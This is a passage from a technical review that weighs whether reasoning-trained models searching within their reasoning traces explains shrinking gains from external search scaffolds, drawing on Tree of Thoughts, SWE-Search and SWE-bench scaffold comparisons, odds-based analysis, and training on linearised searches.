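# Search in reasoning traces as an explanation for shrinking gains from agent scaffolds

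## External search, reasoning traces and forward passes

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and cannot erase what it has written. This makes trial and error difficult, because a poor first step can spoil everything after it. From 2023 on, researchers worked around this by placing the model inside an ordinary program that collected several possible next steps from it, scored them, followed up the promising ones and dropped the rest. Scores on some puzzles rose a great deal, and SWE-Search later applied the idea to software repair. With recent models, such programs often seem to add little.

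One proposed explanation for the shrinking gains is that newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, now try alternatives, back out of dead ends and check their results in their written reasoning. An outside program that does the same things then adds little. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of work on efficient reasoning, gives a cautious version of this explanation, describing such models as "known or believed to have internalized reasoning behaviors" and so less reliant on extra machinery at run time.

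### Tokens, passes and traces

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or a fragment of one. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The text so far goes in, a probability for every possible next token comes out, and the software picks one token and appends it. An answer of five hundred words therefore takes several hundred forward passes. The network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can do only so much work in sequence, and a model that needs a longer chain of computation has to write something down and read it back. (Papers are not always strict about the term. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes a model listing several options in one forward pass, where the strict sense would require a pass for every token of the list.)

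A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its answer. Early on, users obtained such text from ordinary models by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers of reasoning-trained models instead use reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, to teach the models to write long traces that end in correct answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples of these models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the traces of R1's precursor, R1-Zero, grew longer during this training, and how R1 often rechecks a correct answer several times.

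The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its input text, and determines when to call it again. External search is search that the scaffold runs.

### The parts of a search

The state of a search is the point it has reached, which for a language model is usually the problem plus the steps taken so far. Candidate steps extend each state, and an evaluator scores the results. The evaluator may be a test suite, a separately trained reward model or the language model itself. A rule then decides which state to extend next. A breadth-first rule advances a whole level of the tree at a time, while a depth-first rule follows one branch until it succeeds or fails. Monte Carlo tree search explores more on branches whose earlier tries turned out well. Backtracking means returning to an earlier state and taking a different branch.

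Sharon adds a goal test, which decides whether a finished solution is correct, and separates it from the evaluator, which estimates whether an unfinished solution is promising. Some papers on language models conflate the two. For an arithmetic puzzle, the goal test is trivial because anyone can calculate the final expression, but judging a partial attempt takes either good intuition or more search.

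### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early example of external search. It defines a "thought" as a piece of text large enough to judge and small enough to vary, such as one equation or one word in a crossword. A program uses one prompt to get candidate thoughts from the model and another to have it judge each resulting state, then uses a textbook search algorithm to choose which states to explore next. The model needs no further training.

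The best-known test of Tree of Thoughts was the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four given numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% when examples in the prompt led it to write three intermediate equations first. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 74% when the search kept the five best states at each level, and still solved 45% when the search kept only the best one.

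Part of that gain could have come from generating more text, so Yao and colleagues also sampled 100 independent chains of thought per puzzle. At least one chain was right for 49% of the puzzles, even though this method generated slightly more text than the tree search (about 6,700 tokens against 5,500). So the organisation of the attempts mattered as well as their number. In the error analysis, around 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, or about three words, and nothing in the procedure made the model go back and reconsider it, which may explain why the tree search did better.

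These results are from May 2023, and GPT-4 is long out of date, but Tree of Thoughts also helped a later model without reasoning training. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 9% of Game of 24 puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 88% with Tree of Thoughts. One type of puzzle is thin evidence, but the result fits the idea that reasoning training, rather than general improvement, explains the shrinking gains from scaffolds.

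The 2023 experiments also show that a small gain does not prove that idea. With Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 went from 86% to 90% on a sample of 100 grade-school word problems and from 82% to 83% on 100 general-knowledge questions. These gains were small even though GPT-4 wrote no long self-correcting traces. It had few failures left on the first task, and on the second, Yao and colleagues thought it lacked knowledge, which searching through its own thoughts could not supply.

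The Game of 24 version never backtracks, although the method is known for backtracking. Sharon points out that the program cannot return to a state once it falls out of the best five. The crossword version does backtrack, and GPT-4 got 60% of words right with the full method but 20% when the experimenters removed backtracking. The weak part was the evaluator. GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct grid impossible because it did not recognise a rare word, and the program then abandoned a good branch. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling.

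### One puzzle, three ways

Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. One solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

With external search, the program begins by sending the model the four numbers and a request for possible first equations. Suppose three come back, as in the diagram of this puzzle in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

- 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13
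- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10

The program now makes fresh calls, each asking the model to label one set of leftover numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The set 10, 13, 13 cannot make 24. If the model labels it correctly, the program drops it and carries the other two forward. In the next round, 4, 4, 10 might yield 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10 and cannot make 24, and 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The last round multiplies 4 by 6 to get 24.

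Each model call contains only one state of the search tree, and the program keeps the list of what remains to try in memory. This approach takes many calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the original experiment used about 70 states per puzzle and four model calls per state, or about 280 calls to make 24 out of four numbers.

A reasoning-trained model can do the same work in one call. Its trace might run like this (the example is invented):

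> 4 + 9 is 13, so I have 10, 13, 13. 13 + 13 − 10 is 16. 10 + 13 + 13 is 36. That doesn't look possible. Go back. 13 − 9 is 4, which leaves 4, 4, 10. 4 + 4 is 8, and 8 with 10 gives 18, 2 or 80. No. 10 − 4 is 6, leaving 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 is 24. Check: 13, 9, 10, 4, each used once.

This trace contains all the parts of a search. The leftover numbers are the state, "that doesn't look possible" is the evaluation, "go back" is backtracking, and the last line is the goal test. The rule for choosing the next state is no longer explicit, because the tokens the model generates determine which state comes next. This is trace search, and writing out steps is not enough to produce it. GPT-4's chains of thought in 2023 also consisted of written equations, but they went from the first to the third without a second try, and 4% of them succeeded.

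When a model searches within its reasoning trace, failed branches stay in the text and later passes can draw on them, whereas a call in external search normally contains only its own branch. But a trace is sequential even when it describes a tree, so it has to explore branches one at a time, while an external program can explore several in parallel. *TSLM* (2026) notes that the traces of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 remain sequential, and contrasts this with the many model calls and outside coordination that external search requires.

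Real traces look something like the invented one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined examples from o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Consecutive steps in o1's traces often didn't follow from one another, as if the model had jumped to another branch, while R1's traces ran more smoothly and contained more self-evaluation. The appearance of backtracking in a trace doesn't show whether it helps the model reach its answer.

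Finally, the model can write the answer, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), immediately. If it compared 13 − 9 with 4 + 9 at all, it did so inside the forward passes that produced the first tokens. Working out later steps within a forward pass, without writing them down, is called latent planning. A correct immediate answer does not prove that the model planned. GPT-4 solved 7.3% of the puzzles this way, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and others may have been memorized, since the puzzles came from a public website.

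While a system runs, search can happen in the scaffold, in the reasoning trace or in the forward pass. A person can read the scaffold's logs and the trace, but needs special tools to interpret the numbers inside a forward pass. The location of the search therefore matters to anyone who monitors AI systems by reading their reasoning.

Chess allows an unusually direct comparison of external and internal search, because one team studied both with the same model. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly small model purely on game data. Without a search tree, the model listed moves with its estimate of the winning chances for each, and it played at an estimated Elo rating of 2923. An external Monte Carlo search raised that to 2988 with 100 simulated lines per move and to 3209 with 2,000. The team then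 trained the model further on search trees written out as text, so that it could write such a tree within one call, and its play improved as the trees grew. In one position, the model initially ranked the wrong move first but found the only winning move by writing out the tree.

That experiment shows that a model can carry out a search in its reasoning trace instead of relying on an external program, but not that ordinary reasoning training produces this ability, because the researchers supplied the search trees, with a chess engine's evaluations attached. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method of training a model on records of external searches so that it can then search without the external controller.

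Search can happen in all three places at once. A scaffold can run a tree search in which each call goes to a reasoning-trained model. Each call then includes its own search in the reasoning trace, and the forward pass that produces each token may involve some planning. The redundancy claim concerns what the scaffold's search still adds in such a system.

### What else a scaffold does

Search is a small part of most scaffolds. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and sorted its functions into three layers: control of what happens next, tools and the environment they act on, and management of resources such as context. Seven agents use a plain loop as their main control structure. The model picks an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, until the model signals that it has finished. Only two agents, DARS-Agent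 and Moatless Tools, run a tree search.

Tools supply information that a model cannot get by thinking alone, such as the contents of a file or the outcome of a test. Context management deals with the limit on how much text a model can take in at once; Rombaut counted seven ways of shortening a history that has grown too long. A fixed workflow sets the order of the stages in advance. Agentless, another of the 13, combines a fixed workflow with external search. It runs ten stages in sequence, and one of them generates a batch of candidate repairs, 20 by default. A majority vote then picks one, which makes this a flat form of search.

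Tools can also make it harder to separate a scaffold's search from a model's own. A model that can run code doesn't need to reason through the Game of 24, because a short program can try every expression. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested how models solve such puzzles by reasoning, so the models were told not to use code, and ChatGPT's coding tool had to be switched off. Running such a program is still search, but the model chooses to run it and the scaffold only provides the tool.

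The explanation applies only to the scaffold's external search. A model that backtracks fluently in its trace still cannot read a file it hasn't been given, and it still runs out of context. The claim that scaffolds no longer matter is much stronger. Even within search, some of the scaffold's work has no counterpart in a trace. When a coding agent backtracks, the scaffold has to undo the agent's changes to the files. DARS-Agent resets the whole environment and replays every action from the root of the tree to the chosen branch, while Moatless Tools holds the edits in memory instead of writing them to disk.

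The quantity to measure is therefore the search gain, which is the change in score when external search is added and the model, tools and tasks stay the same. Moatless Tools is well suited to this because the same inner agent can run under a plain loop or Monte Carlo tree search with no change to its code. Many published comparisons do not isolate the search gain. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) ran Tree of Thoughts on Llama and GPT-4o models across a range of tasks. On arithmetic word problems, it did worse than plain chain-of-thought prompting because the models were poor judges of their own intermediate steps. The o1 models did very well on those problems, but the researchers gave them only a plain prompt because they generate their own steps. The results therefore do not show how external search would have changed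 o1's scores.

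## How much external search adds to coding agents, and whether the gain has shrunk

Software repair is well suited to measuring search gain because running tests shows whether an attempt worked. Most of the measurements use SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the human developers' fix. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human annotators screened for unclear instructions and unfair tests.

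Evidence that the gain from search has shrunk on such tasks is limited. There is a reasonable measurement from 2024, but there are few comparable measurements for newer models.

### SWE-Search

SWE-Search (October 2024) adds Monte Carlo tree search to Moatless Tools, one of the two tree-searching agents in Rombaut's collection. Each node in the tree consists of a state of the repository and a record of how the agent reached it. Actions such as searching the code, revising the plan or editing a file lead from one node to the next. The scaffold saves the code at each node so the agent can backtrack.

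The search repeats four steps:

1. The scaffold picks a place in the tree to continue from, using the formula below.
2. The language model takes one more action from there, and the scaffold stores the result as a new node.
3. Under a different prompt, the model acts as a "value agent". It reads what has happened so far and returns a score with a written explanation.
4. The scaffold passes the score back up the tree, which updates the estimates for the earlier nodes that led there.

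If the search later returns to the parent node, the model also gets the explanation, which may lead it to act differently the second time.

The selection formula gives each possible continuation a number, and the search follows the highest:

> UCT(s, a) = V(s, a) + C · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + α · e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ · √d

Here s is a state, a is an action from that state, and d is the depth in the tree. V(s, a) is the action's estimated value, based on the value agent's scores, so the first term favours actions that have scored well. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has tried less often. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of those visits that went on to this action. If the search has visited a state ten times, an action it has tried once gets a bonus almost three times as large as one it has tried eight times. The constant C sets the weight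 of this bonus.

These two terms are standard in game-playing programs, and SWE-Search adds the other two. The α term is a bonus for shallow nodes that fades with depth at a rate set by β. It encourages the agent to try several approaches early, while it is still locating the fault. The γ term is a penalty that grows with depth, which stops the search from following one line of work forever.

A game program can also judge a position by playing the game to the end and seeing who wins. The equivalent for software repair is slow, and the agent has no access to the hidden tests that would show whether a patch works, so it relies on the value agent's judgment instead. It also can't use those tests to choose between patches if the search produces several complete ones. SWE-Search has instances of the model debate up to five of them, and a judge picks one. When at least one candidate was correct,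 the value agent's scores alone picked a correct one 73% of the time, and the debate did so 84% of the time.

The developers ran five models on SWE-bench Lite, with and without the search. None of the five had reasoning training.

| Model | Solved without search | Solved with search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 6.7 |
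| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 4.1 |

The reported mean relative gain is 23%, which seems to come from dividing each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the score without search, which is more usual, gives about 30%.

Any single row of the table could be luck. GPT-4o's gain amounts to 16 more solved tasks out of 300, and coding agents are erratic: Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified spread over as much as 6 points. But all five models improved, by 5 points on average, and that is much harder to put down to chance. So external search did add something for models of that generation. (It also used many more model calls than the plain agent, and the comparison doesn't correct for this. Some of the gain may come from simply having more attempts.)

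A different kind of search also improved results with models from the same period. Many coding agents work inside software containers whose intermediate states are hard to save and restore, which rules out most tree searches. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina used two methods that avoid this problem. One looks a single step ahead and chooses among candidate actions, and the other chooses among several complete attempts. In both, a trained model estimates the value of each candidate. Together, the methods doubled the average success rate of a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, to 40.8%, and they brought similar improvements with GPT-4o.

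### Step scoring on GPT-5-mini

*SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan, 2026) applies something close to the single-step method to GPT-5-mini, a reasoning-trained model. It builds on mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold that runs the model in a loop, by adding a separately trained reward model. The reward model scores several candidate actions at each step, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. The agent doesn't build a search tree or return to earlier states, so this is a limited form of external search.

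To train the reward model, Dihan collected an agent's attempts at the 1,794 SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified subset and scored each action with heuristics. The agent earned credit for running a command successfully, opening a relevant file, editing the right file or making tests pass, and lost credit for repeating earlier actions. This produced more than 15,000 training examples.

On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 30 steps per task, the plain loop solved 57% and the version with step scoring solved 51%. Step scoring shortened the average attempt from 15.2 steps to 12.2 but raised its cost from 2.9 cents to 5.3.

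The sample is far too small to conclude, from this result and Zainullina's, that choosing among actions helped the older models and hurts the newer one. With 100 tasks in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, if we treat the two sets of results as independent. A 95% interval then runs from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 8, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit as large as SWE-Search's.

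The reward model also barely distinguished success from failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average reward was 0.4894 on tasks the agent solved and 0.4818 on tasks it didn't. Choosing actions by such a score would probably not help any model much, so the weak reward model could explain the result even if reasoning training played no part.

Dihan's results table also lists SWE-Search at 31%, 26 points below a plain loop, but it is unclear whether that figure comes from a new run on GPT-5-mini. SWE-Search scored exactly 31.0% with GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite in 2024, and Dihan doesn't say that it was run again or give its average number of steps. However, the row lists a cost of 27.4 cents per task, which matches no figure in the original SWE-Search paper and so suggests a new run. Given this uncertainty, the 31% should not count as evidence about GPT-5-mini. Even if it came from a new run, comparing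 it with mini-SWE-agent's score would not isolate the gain from search, because the two systems have different tools and prompts. The right baseline for SWE-Search is Moatless Tools with the search switched off.

### Studies that swap the whole scaffold

Larger and more careful studies exist, but they compare entire scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a benchmark of longer software tasks and ran each of three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a bare command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit.

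| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

(The last column comes from unrounded scores.) The scaffold often affected token use more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

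*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a submission to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, found an even larger contrast between scores and token use on 50 command-line tasks. Across three open-source scaffolds, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved between 48% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved between 38% and 46%. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the scaffold Goose and more than 1.1 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many. With so few tasks, the statistical intervals for the differences in score all included zero, except the interval for the largest difference, which only just reached it.

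In *ContextBench* (2026), GPT-5 solved between 45.2% and 51.2% of 500 tasks, depending on which of five scaffolds it ran in. With the plain mini-SWE-agent, it solved 47.2%. The benchmark mainly measures how well agents find the code relevant to a repair, and the elaborate scaffolds often did worse at this than the plain one.

None of these studies turns search on and off, so their numbers can't confirm that search no longer helps. Swapping scaffolds changes the system prompt, the tools, the handling of long histories and sometimes the time limits, all at once. mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode differ in the tools they offer, but not in whether they run a tree search. If they perform about equally, that is evidence about those tools, not about what a tree search would add to any of them.

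ContextBench includes one scaffold, Agentless, that normally uses a flat form of external search, voting among patches. It came last of the five, at 45.2%. But Agentless also differs from the others in its fixed workflow and its way of finding relevant code, so the voting may have helped while the other differences hurt.

Large differences between scaffolds are also hard to interpret. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on a set of 445 tasks. This deficit was associated with responses that hit the output length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on 45 especially hard tasks. Neither difference has an evident connection to search.

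Liu and Han also reran many of the combinations unchanged, a control that most such comparisons lack. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent.

An analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues seems to contradict the small spreads. They studied results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models and benchmarks ranging from web browsing to scientific programming, and often runs a model in more than one scaffold. After controlling for price and benchmark, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in performance than the choice of model did. In Dan and colleagues' data, however, the model accounts for more of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds (2.7%) than the scaffold does (0.3%). The task accounts for 32%, and most of the rest comes from differences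 between runs.

The two findings come from different samples of scaffolds and models. Dan and colleagues compared three competent general-purpose coding scaffolds, on models that solve nearly every task. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared a scaffold built for a particular benchmark with one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code. They note that their results depend heavily on this general-purpose baseline, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The variance shares also depend on how much the models and scaffolds in each sample differ.

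Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter more for estimating the gain from search. Their definition of a scaffold includes tools, memory, prompts and written instructions as well as sampling several answers and choosing among them, and their data is too coarse to separate these. The data also doesn't cover a long enough period to show whether the effects of scaffolds have grown or shrunk. The analysis is therefore good evidence against the broad claim that scaffolds have stopped mattering, but it provides almost no evidence about whether search has stopped mattering.

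*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it is built around a tree of saved states. The model chooses which state to resume, and the scaffold stores and restores them. After reinforcement learning, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified with this system, compared with 43.3% when trained in FoldAgent, which hands off parts of the work to separate branches and then condenses them. An 11.6-point gap is large for 2026, but the coding comparison didn't include a plain loop, and both systems could keep only about 32,000 tokens in context at a time. Under such a limit, a tree helps by keeping abandoned attempts out of the model's context, whether or not it leads to better choices about what to try. On research questions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained under the same context limit scored 41.5% with a plain loop and 48.8% with the tree, but this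 gain could also come from the cleaner context rather than better choices.

### Points and odds

Even a well-measured fall in the gain from search would need to be interpreted carefully, because a model that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most 5 points. Gundlach and colleagues transformed their scores because going from 94% to 95% may take more improvement than gaining one point near the middle of the scale.

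A simple way to allow for it is to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Without search, GPT-4o's odds on SWE-bench Lite were 0.257/0.743, or about 0.35. With SWE-Search they were 0.310/0.690, or about 0.45. The search multiplied the odds by 1.3 (for the other four models the factor was between 1.4 and 1.5). If the factor stays at 1.3 while the model improves, the gain in points changes as follows:

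| Score without search | Score with search, if the odds rise by a factor of 1.3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25.7% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 56.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 75.2% | 5.2 |
| 90% | 92.1% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.1 |

The bottom row is plausible. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solves all but four tasks (99.4%) in SWE-Bench Pro V2. On that benchmark, a search as effective as SWE-Search would solve less than one extra task.

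But the ceiling has a serious effect only near the top of the scale. For a factor of 1.3, the gain in points is largest at a baseline of about 47%, and at 70% it is still about what it was for GPT-4o. So the ceiling can't explain a gain that disappears in the middle of the scale. GPT-5-mini scored 57% in Dihan's plain loop, where the same factor would have added 6 points. Step scoring instead lowered the score by 6 points, and if that loss is real, it needs another explanation.

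Kimi K3 and Inkling also look more alike when the spread between scaffolds is measured in odds. The spread is 1.7 points for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, but the best scaffold's odds of success are about 1.8 times the worst's for Kimi K3 and about 2.1 times for Inkling. Kimi K3 failed roughly 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode, a considerable difference given how few tasks it failed.

One could equally assume that search fixes a constant share of failures, instead of multiplying the odds of success by a constant. SWE-Search fixed a net 7% or so of GPT-4o's failures. At that rate, search would add about 2 points at a baseline of 70% and less than half a point at 95%, so the gain would fall sooner than under the constant-odds assumption. It would fall faster still if the remaining failures are the ones where more attempts don't help.

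More search won't reliably fix some of the remaining failures, because the tasks are defective. When Dan and colleagues audited the original SWE-Bench Pro, they repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a program to strip the ending ".app" from a name, but neither the instructions nor the code mentioned this requirement. The highest achievable score on an unrepaired benchmark may therefore be well below 100%, in which case gains from search will flatten before scores look saturated.

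*SE-Agent* (2025) comes closest to testing one search method across successive models, and it shows how much the choice of measure matters. SE-Agent makes several complete attempts at a repair, has the model criticise and revise them, combines parts of different attempts, and picks the best by a scoring rule. It scored 112% higher than SWE-agent, an ordinary scaffold, with Llama 3.1 70B, 80% higher with GPT-4o and 51% higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude 4 Sonnet the score rose from 66.6% to 80.0%, a relative gain of 20%.

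Most of that apparent decline is arithmetic, because relative gains have to fall as the baseline rises. A score of 66.6% can't double. The gain was about 21 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 61.2%, and 13 points for Claude 4 Sonnet. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.3 for the first model and 2.0 for the second, so there may have been a small decline between them. The series is also flawed as a test of the reasoning explanation because the Claude 4 Sonnet run used a newer version of SWE-agent. In addition, both Claude models can work with or without a long reasoning trace, so the series doesn't separate models with reasoning training from models without it.

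### The missing measurement

For search in particular, then, the shrinkage is plausible and poorly established. The gains of 2024 are real. Gains in points must get small on benchmarks that current models nearly saturate, and that much follows from arithmetic alone. Whether search now does less for a model that still has plenty of failures left is a separate matter, and the direct coding evidence on it from a reasoning-trained model is Dihan's 100 tasks with a weak reward model. SE-Agent, on models up to mid-2025, points to a modest decline at most. (The best-known case of search becoming unnecessary, OpenAI's move from o1-ioi to o3, comes from programming contests.)

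The literature lacks an experiment that runs one search method, unchanged, on successive models from GPT-4o's generation to the present and compares each result with the same agent without the search. Moatless Tools would make this fairly easy because its search can be switched on or off. Models that let the user turn off the reasoning trace would be especially useful. If search in the trace has made external search redundant, then for the same model and tasks, external search should help more with the trace off than with it on. A general improvement in models would not produce that difference.

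The tasks would be hard to choose, because a set that leaves the newest models room for improvement may be nearly impossible for older ones. Multiplying the odds of success by a constant factor adds very few percentage points when the success rate is near zero, just as it does near 100%. The set would therefore need a wide range of difficulty, and the comparison would have to be in odds as well as percentage points.

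The comparison would also need many tasks. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. At a baseline of 95%, SWE-Search's factor would produce a gain of only 1 point, and an 80% chance of detecting that would take more than 5,000 tasks in each condition if the outcomes were independent. Running both conditions on the same tasks or repeating the runs would reduce that number somewhat. But on a nearly saturated benchmark of a few hundred tasks, the results usually wouldn't distinguish a search that works as well as it did in 2024 from one that does nothing.

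## How training teaches a model to search in its reasoning trace

If search in the reasoning trace has made external search redundant, training must have taught models to search in text. Developers know two ways to teach this. They can write out searches as text, including the wrong turns, and train a model to continue such texts. Or they can let a model write anything before it answers, and reward it when the answer is right. The clearest experiments with written-out searches date from 2024 and used small models trained on puzzles. They are old for this field, but they show what a model has to learn.

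### Writing a search out as text

Ordinary training text contains few records of people searching for a solution. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* illustrates this with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that pivots from point to point. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced theory, yet only a handful of the roughly 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work. The finished solution is easy to find online, but hardly anyone has written up the failed attempts, so a model trained on such text gets examples of finished proofs but very little information about how people find them.

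Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, supplied the missing part for one puzzle. Countdown works like the Game of 24, but the target varies from puzzle to puzzle. One of their problems has the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target 18. Here is a small part of its search tree:

```
74, 24, 36, 44   (target 18)
├── 44 − 36 = 8, leaving 74, 24, 8
│   ├── 74 − 8 = 66, leaving 24, 66    dead end
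│   └── 24 − 8 = 16, leaving 74, 16    dead end
└── 74 − 44 = 30, leaving 24, 36, 30
    └── 36 − 24 = 12, leaving 30, 12
        └── 30 − 12 = 18               target
```

To linearise the tree, a program walks through it and writes down each visit in order, including the returns to earlier states:

```
Numbers 74, 24, 36, 44. Target 18.
Try 44 − 36 = 8. Left: 74, 24, 8.
Try 74 − 8 = 66. Left: 24, 66. Dead end.
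Back to 74, 24, 8.
Try 24 − 8 = 16. Left: 74, 16. Dead end.
Back to 74, 24, 36, 44.
Try 74 − 44 = 30. Left: 24, 36, 30.
Try 36 − 24 = 12. Left: 30, 12.
Try 30 − 12 = 18. Target reached.
```

(This wording is simplified, and the original texts number every node.) A language model can learn to continue this text like any other. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out the current state, the moves between branches and the check against the target, but left out the estimates of how promising each state was. The model had to learn to make those estimates to predict which branch came next.

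They generated 500,000 such texts with 12 simple search programs, some breadth-first and some depth-first. About 57% of the texts reached a solution. A 250-million-parameter model trained from scratch on these texts solved 51.3% of puzzles with new sets of numbers. An identical model trained only on clean solutions to the same puzzles solved 25.7%, even though its training data contained 500,000 correct solutions and the first model's contained only 285,000.

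Some of this advantage must come from the extra tries, since a model trained only on clean solutions commits to its first equation. But the search-trained model did more than replay one of the programs. The states it visited overlapped with those of any single program by at most 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. It solved slightly fewer puzzles than the programs did on average. Unlike the programs, it had to do its own arithmetic, and it made about two mistakes per search.

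A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), combined the two kinds of training text. It took a failed search by the model, found where the model had missed the next correct step, inserted that step and let the model resume. The resulting text contained the right solution but still resembled what the model might write, which makes it easier to learn from.

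### Mazes of increasing size

Writing out a search should help more on harder problems, because a model can lengthen its trace to suit the problem but can't lengthen a forward pass. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this with mazes in *Beyond A\**. They used A-star, a standard route-finding algorithm that keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest total of steps already taken and estimated steps still to go. They logged every operation as a short string of tokens. For example, the line "create 1 1 c2 c1" adds the square at (1, 1) to the list and records that it is two steps from the start and an estimated one step from the goal.

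Some models learned to write this log and then the route, while others learned to write only the route. The route-only models kept up reasonably well on small mazes, but their accuracy dropped rapidly as the mazes grew, while the models that wrote out the search stayed comparatively accurate. On larger mazes, even the smallest search-trained model, with 15 million parameters, was more accurate than route-only models with up to 175 million.

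The result has limits. Each model in that comparison had 64 attempts at every maze, and a maze counted as solved if any attempt found a shortest route. With enough training examples, the route-only models also became good at predicting routes, so a model can learn the task without writing out the search. The difference was smaller on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A search-trained model with 175 million parameters found the best solution in 93.2% of puzzles, compared with 92.2% for a route-only model more than four times its size.

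*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* compares the maze curves with results on HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems. The o1 models wrote about as many tokens as human solutions contain on the easiest problems but far more on harder ones, where their lead over most models without reasoning training also widened. The resemblance is suggestive, but o1 differed from those models in more than its traces, whereas Lehnert and colleagues could change only the training text.

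An A-star log can grow exponentially with the length of the route, and some of the Sokoban logs ran to nearly 100,000 tokens. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) starts from the idea that language models update a written state more reliably than an internal one, and then addresses the growth of the text. Its model learns to maintain pointers into the text, so each step of the plan requires only a small part of it. Computation per step stays nearly constant, and plans fail less often than when the model reads everything it has written so far. So a model may not need a complete record of its search, or be able to use one well.

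### Rewarding only the answer

Linearised search needs someone to supply the searches. For Countdown and mazes a short program will do it, but nobody has such a program for most of mathematics or software engineering. Reinforcement learning gets round this because the model produces its own traces. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning-trained model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, state the goal of the training in a single formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

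> maximise over θ: E[ r(x, y, a) ], with (x, a) drawn from D and (z, y) drawn from πθ( · | x)

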